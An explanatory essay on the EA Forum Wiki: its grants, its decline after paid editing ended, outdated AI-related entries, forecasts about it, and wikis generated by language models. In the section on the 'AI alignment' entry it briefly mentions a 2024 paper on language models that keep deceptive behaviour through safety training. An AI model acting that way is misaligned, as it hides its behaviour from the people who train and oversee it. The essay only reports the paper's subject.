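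Many users may not have known there was more to the wiki than tags. One long-time but infrequent visitor to the forum found the wiki section only after reading the evaluation. He liked it, but said that neither reading nor writing posts had ever led him to it. In January 2022, Young (2022) asked forum users, *Do you use the EA Wiki?* One respondent asked whether the wiki was the page behind a tag, and said she liked having both an overview and a list of posts there. Young wished he could trust an entry to sum up the articles below it, but found only a quick overview.

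### The third grant

In late 2021, the EAIF renewed the funding for five months, with a fifth of Stafforini's time set aside for exploring other projects. Daniel and colleagues said they wanted to help him find work that might do even more good, and that they had based this plan on Sempere's evaluation, their own impressions of the wiki and conversations with Stafforini. They paid $1,700 for the evaluation, enough for 30 hours of Sempere's time, though he estimated he had spent 50 to 80. They also invited others to evaluate projects the fund had supported.

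Stafforini wrote in the thread Young had started that he planned to experiment more and write less. He was considering a more ambitious encyclopedia modeled on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with long articles commissioned from experts inside and outside the movement. The tags might then keep only a definition of one to three sentences and perhaps a short reading list. He did not yet know whether the wiki should become part of the new encyclopedia or stay separate.

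## What became of the wiki from 2022 to 2026

### The end of the paid work

The third grant paid Stafforini for five months, and he was still editing entries in July 2022. Nobody seems to have announced when the paid work ended. By May 2023 he was telling forum users that he no longer worked on the wiki and did not know whether anyone was assigned to review proposed entries. Lizka, a forum administrator, replied that she sometimes approved or removed new entries in batches but was not prioritizing this. She hoped the wiki would get more attention within a couple of months. There is no sign that CEA or the funds paid anyone to replace Stafforini.

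Lizka also added a note to the EA Wiki's FAQ that the process for proposing entries was "mostly on hiatus right now, as of May 2023". The FAQ still included an instruction for contributors to leave the formatting of references to an assistant, whose job had depended on the grants.

Stafforini had done a lot of small editorial work that readers rarely saw. When a volunteer wrote an entry called "Abuse", for example, he argued that the posts it would collect had too little in common. He suggested an entry on community health instead, held a poll, and deleted "Abuse" when the vote went against it. After he left, a user who could not find the right label for a post created "International cooperation". A few days later, the user noticed that the wiki already had "International relations" and had to ask the administrators to remove the new page.

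In 2022 Stafforini started publishing Future Matters, a newsletter on existential risk, which he paused in March 2023. According to *About*, a page on his website, he later became executive director of Tlön, a small nonprofit that translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. He is now in charge of automating workflows at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. On that page he mentions neither the wiki nor the encyclopedia of commissioned articles he had considered in January 2022.

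### Old text above new posts

The forum now calls the wiki's pages "topics", and their web addresses contain that word instead of "tag". The pages still work as Gertler described in 2021. The lists of tagged posts have kept growing, but much of the text above them has hardly changed since Stafforini's time.

Six EA Forum Wiki pages on AI risk illustrate this: *AI alignment*, *AI governance*, *AI race*, *Public communication on AI safety*, *AI safety* and the entry on the LTFF.

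| Entry | Latest known change to the text | Newest post known to have the tag |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 22 July 2022 | February 2026 |
| AI governance | 22 July 2022 | May 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About August 2022 | Not known |
| AI race | March 2023 | About December 2024 |
| Public communication on AI safety | 27 November 2023 | January 2024 |
| AI safety | 2024 or later | Not known |

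The text of "AI alignment" consists of a one-sentence definition, a sentence on how highly the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranks the problem, and a short reading list from 2020. According to its revision history, Stafforini and a user called Leo, probably his assistant Leonardo, made the ten most recent edits. The last of these added 16 characters and removed 40, so the last substantive change was earlier. Users added the tag to about seven posts in two weeks of February 2025, according to its log. The posts listed below the text include a 2024 paper on language models that keep deceptive behaviour through safety training, a subject the text doesn't mention.

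The article "AI governance" cites nothing later than 2021, although the posts listed below it cover the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill from 2024. In March 2025, the article's log had six new posts from about two days. One was a study of how long a task AI systems can complete, by METR, an organisation that tests them. Three others had "Promethean Governance" in the title, including one on the lessons of the Venetian doge for AI institutions. New posts were still being added to the list without an editor, as Gertler expected, but nobody had changed the recommended readings since 2022.

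In December 2025, the entry on the LTFF still gave the fund's payouts as over $8.9 million "as of August 2022". The writer had dated the figure, following the style guide, so readers can at least see that it is old. Gertler had expected someone to check entries on core organisations about once a year, even in his scenario of minimal volunteer upkeep.

Some people kept editing. Someone added a 2024 timeline to the reading list of "AI safety", and Sarah Cheng, of the forum's staff, edited "Public communication on AI safety", which consists of one long sentence about what the tag covers. Six entries are too few to estimate how quickly the whole wiki became outdated. But AI was one of the movement's main causes and the field was changing quickly, so volunteers would have had more reason to keep these entries current than most others.

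### What people had predicted

In *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, Stafforini estimated a 65% chance that he or a replacement would work on the wiki full-time for at least five years. That period would have ended in March 2026, but he had stopped by May 2023.

The anonymous commenter was right to worry more about CEA's commitment than about Stafforini's motivation. Stafforini reported burnout in 2021, but the wiki could have continued after he left if somebody had wanted to pay for a successor.

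In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Vollmer had put the chance of good long-term maintenance at 35%. He did not define good maintenance, but the wiki's later condition does not seem to meet any reasonable definition. His forecast therefore looks better than Stafforini's, though they were predicting different things. One failure is weak evidence about either man's calibration, since events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 65% chance still fail to happen 35% of the time.

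Stafforini had also posted questions about the wiki on Metaculus, a website where users forecast future events. For the question *By 2023, will the Effective Altruism Wiki be "alive"?*, 31 forecasters gave a median probability of 79%, but it resolved as No. The wiki was still online and people were still editing it in 2023, so "alive" must have required more than that.

The wiki's readership was disappointing too. On the Metaculus question *By 2023, what fraction of total traffic to the Effective Altruism Forum*, the median forecast for the wiki's share was 8.0%, but the result was 3.8%. Forecasters had put only about a quarter of their combined probability on a figure that low.

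The forecasts about the text were closer. *By 2023, how many words of content will have been published* (2021) had a median forecast of 204,000 words, and the result was about 176,500. *By 2023, what fraction of total content published on the Effective Altruism* (2021) had a median forecast of 18.3% for the volunteers' share, and the result was 16.9%. Volunteers had therefore written nearly 30,000 words by the end of 2022, up from about 18,000 in September 2021. They added roughly 750 words a month, enough for three entries of average length.

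Two results beat the forecasts. The wiki grew 2.94 times as fast as LessWrong's, almost double the median forecast of 1.5 in *By 2023, how fast will the Effective Altruism Wiki have grown* (2021). The best entries also scored slightly higher than forecasters had expected in *By 2023, what will be the quality of the best articles published* (2021). Stafforini and his helpers had kept writing, but the wiki lacked readers, and after he left it also lacked a writer.

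### Opinions on small wikis

In April 2022, nikos announced the Forecasting Wiki. A commenter asked why its founders did not write for Wikipedia or merge with the EA wiki, since wikis need a critical mass of users. Someone from the EA wiki, apparently Stafforini, replied that he and nikos had discussed a merger but decided that the planned articles were too specialised. He said he was still interested in some kind of "meta-wiki" that would bring together forecasting, rationality and effective altruism.

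Another commenter thought that small wikis rarely succeed and that people barely read or updated even the EA Forum's, and suggested merging it with LessWrong's tags. "Good content gathers dust on those isolated wikis", the commenter wrote, regretting that Wikipedia would not accept all of it. The traffic figures support the complaint about low readership, since the EA wiki drew less than 4% of the forum's traffic. But the wiki was not isolated, because it was part of a busy forum whose posts linked to it. Merging small wikis might have saved their editors some duplicated work, but there is little reason to think it would have brought in many more readers.

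Gwern, an independent writer, argues that wikis allowing competing versions of a page have too few editors, whose work is spread so thinly that every version dies. He says successful wikis usually have one shared version and a small group who do most of the editing, such as the few super-fans who dominate a fan wiki. The EA wiki fit this description in 2021, when two people made 90% of the edits by Sempere's count, so its small group of editors was not in itself a sign of failure. But unlike super-fans, who edit for free, the person who wrote most of the EA wiki's text needed a salary.

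### Entries written by language models

A language model can now draft an entry in minutes. The Longterm Wiki, which covers AI safety and the organisations around effective altruism, consists entirely of text written by language models. Its creator calls it experimental, something between an official wiki and a personal project, and makes most of it with Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The pages are meant to represent roughly the median longtermist's view, and each has an importance rating. Claude, the model behind the agent, estimates many of the percentages and letter grades, and the creator warns that any without a citation may be a guess.

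A basic page costs about $3 to $6 to generate, and a more polished one perhaps $10 to $30. An average 230-word entry in Stafforini's wiki cost about $180, based on Sempere's figure of $0.79 per published word. Five hundred basic pages would cost at most $3,000, less than a tenth of the third grant, so their owner could afford to regenerate them all every year. That would do much to solve the problem that EA Concepts and then Stafforini's wiki failed to solve.

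None of these prices includes paying a person to check the result. If a knowledgeable editor needed half an hour for each page, 500 pages would take 250 hours, and much of that work would have to be repeated whenever the model rewrote them. With cheap drafts, the editor's job becomes finding the mistakes, choosing the readings and deciding which topics deserve a page.

Readers also have less need of a short entry. Someone who wants a definition of AI takeoff can ask a chatbot for one, and then ask for the explanation that the wiki's single sentence leaves out. The Longterm Wiki's creator suggests that people have their own language model summarise the relevant parts of the site. The one-paragraph entries that took most of Stafforini's effort are the easiest to replace this way. An entry written by a person is still worth having if its author has read the sources and the reader can look them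 up. The licence on Stafforini's forum profile lets anyone reuse his wiki edits with credit, so an AI-written encyclopedia could build on them.

Two articles about the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on alignment, show how much sources matter. The EA Forum Wiki's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the site's beta version to 10 July 2018 and its official launch to 29 October, with a citation for each. The article on LLMpedia, an open encyclopedia that language models generate, attributes criticism of the site to unnamed "mainstream AI researchers at institutions like MIT and Stanford University" without citing a source. The criticism is plausible, but readers can't find out who made it. The comparison is a little unfair, since a launch date is easier to cite than a prevailing opinion, and a careless human could have written the same passage.

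The Longterm Wiki dates Stafforini's own first grant to January 2020 and marks the record as confirmed, but the LTFF's report gives a payout date of 15 April 2020. The fund is the better authority on its own payments. The software may have had only the year and filled in the first month, or January may refer to an earlier step, such as the application. Either way, "confirmed" does not mean that somebody compared the date with the fund's report.

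One wrong date shows that the label doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it is almost no evidence of how often the site is wrong. Estimating the error rate would require checking a random sample of the site's claims against primary sources. Even then, finding five errors in 100 claims would be compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A sample of human-written pages would need the same check, since people make mistakes too, and Gertler and Daniel had both credited this grant to the wrong fund.
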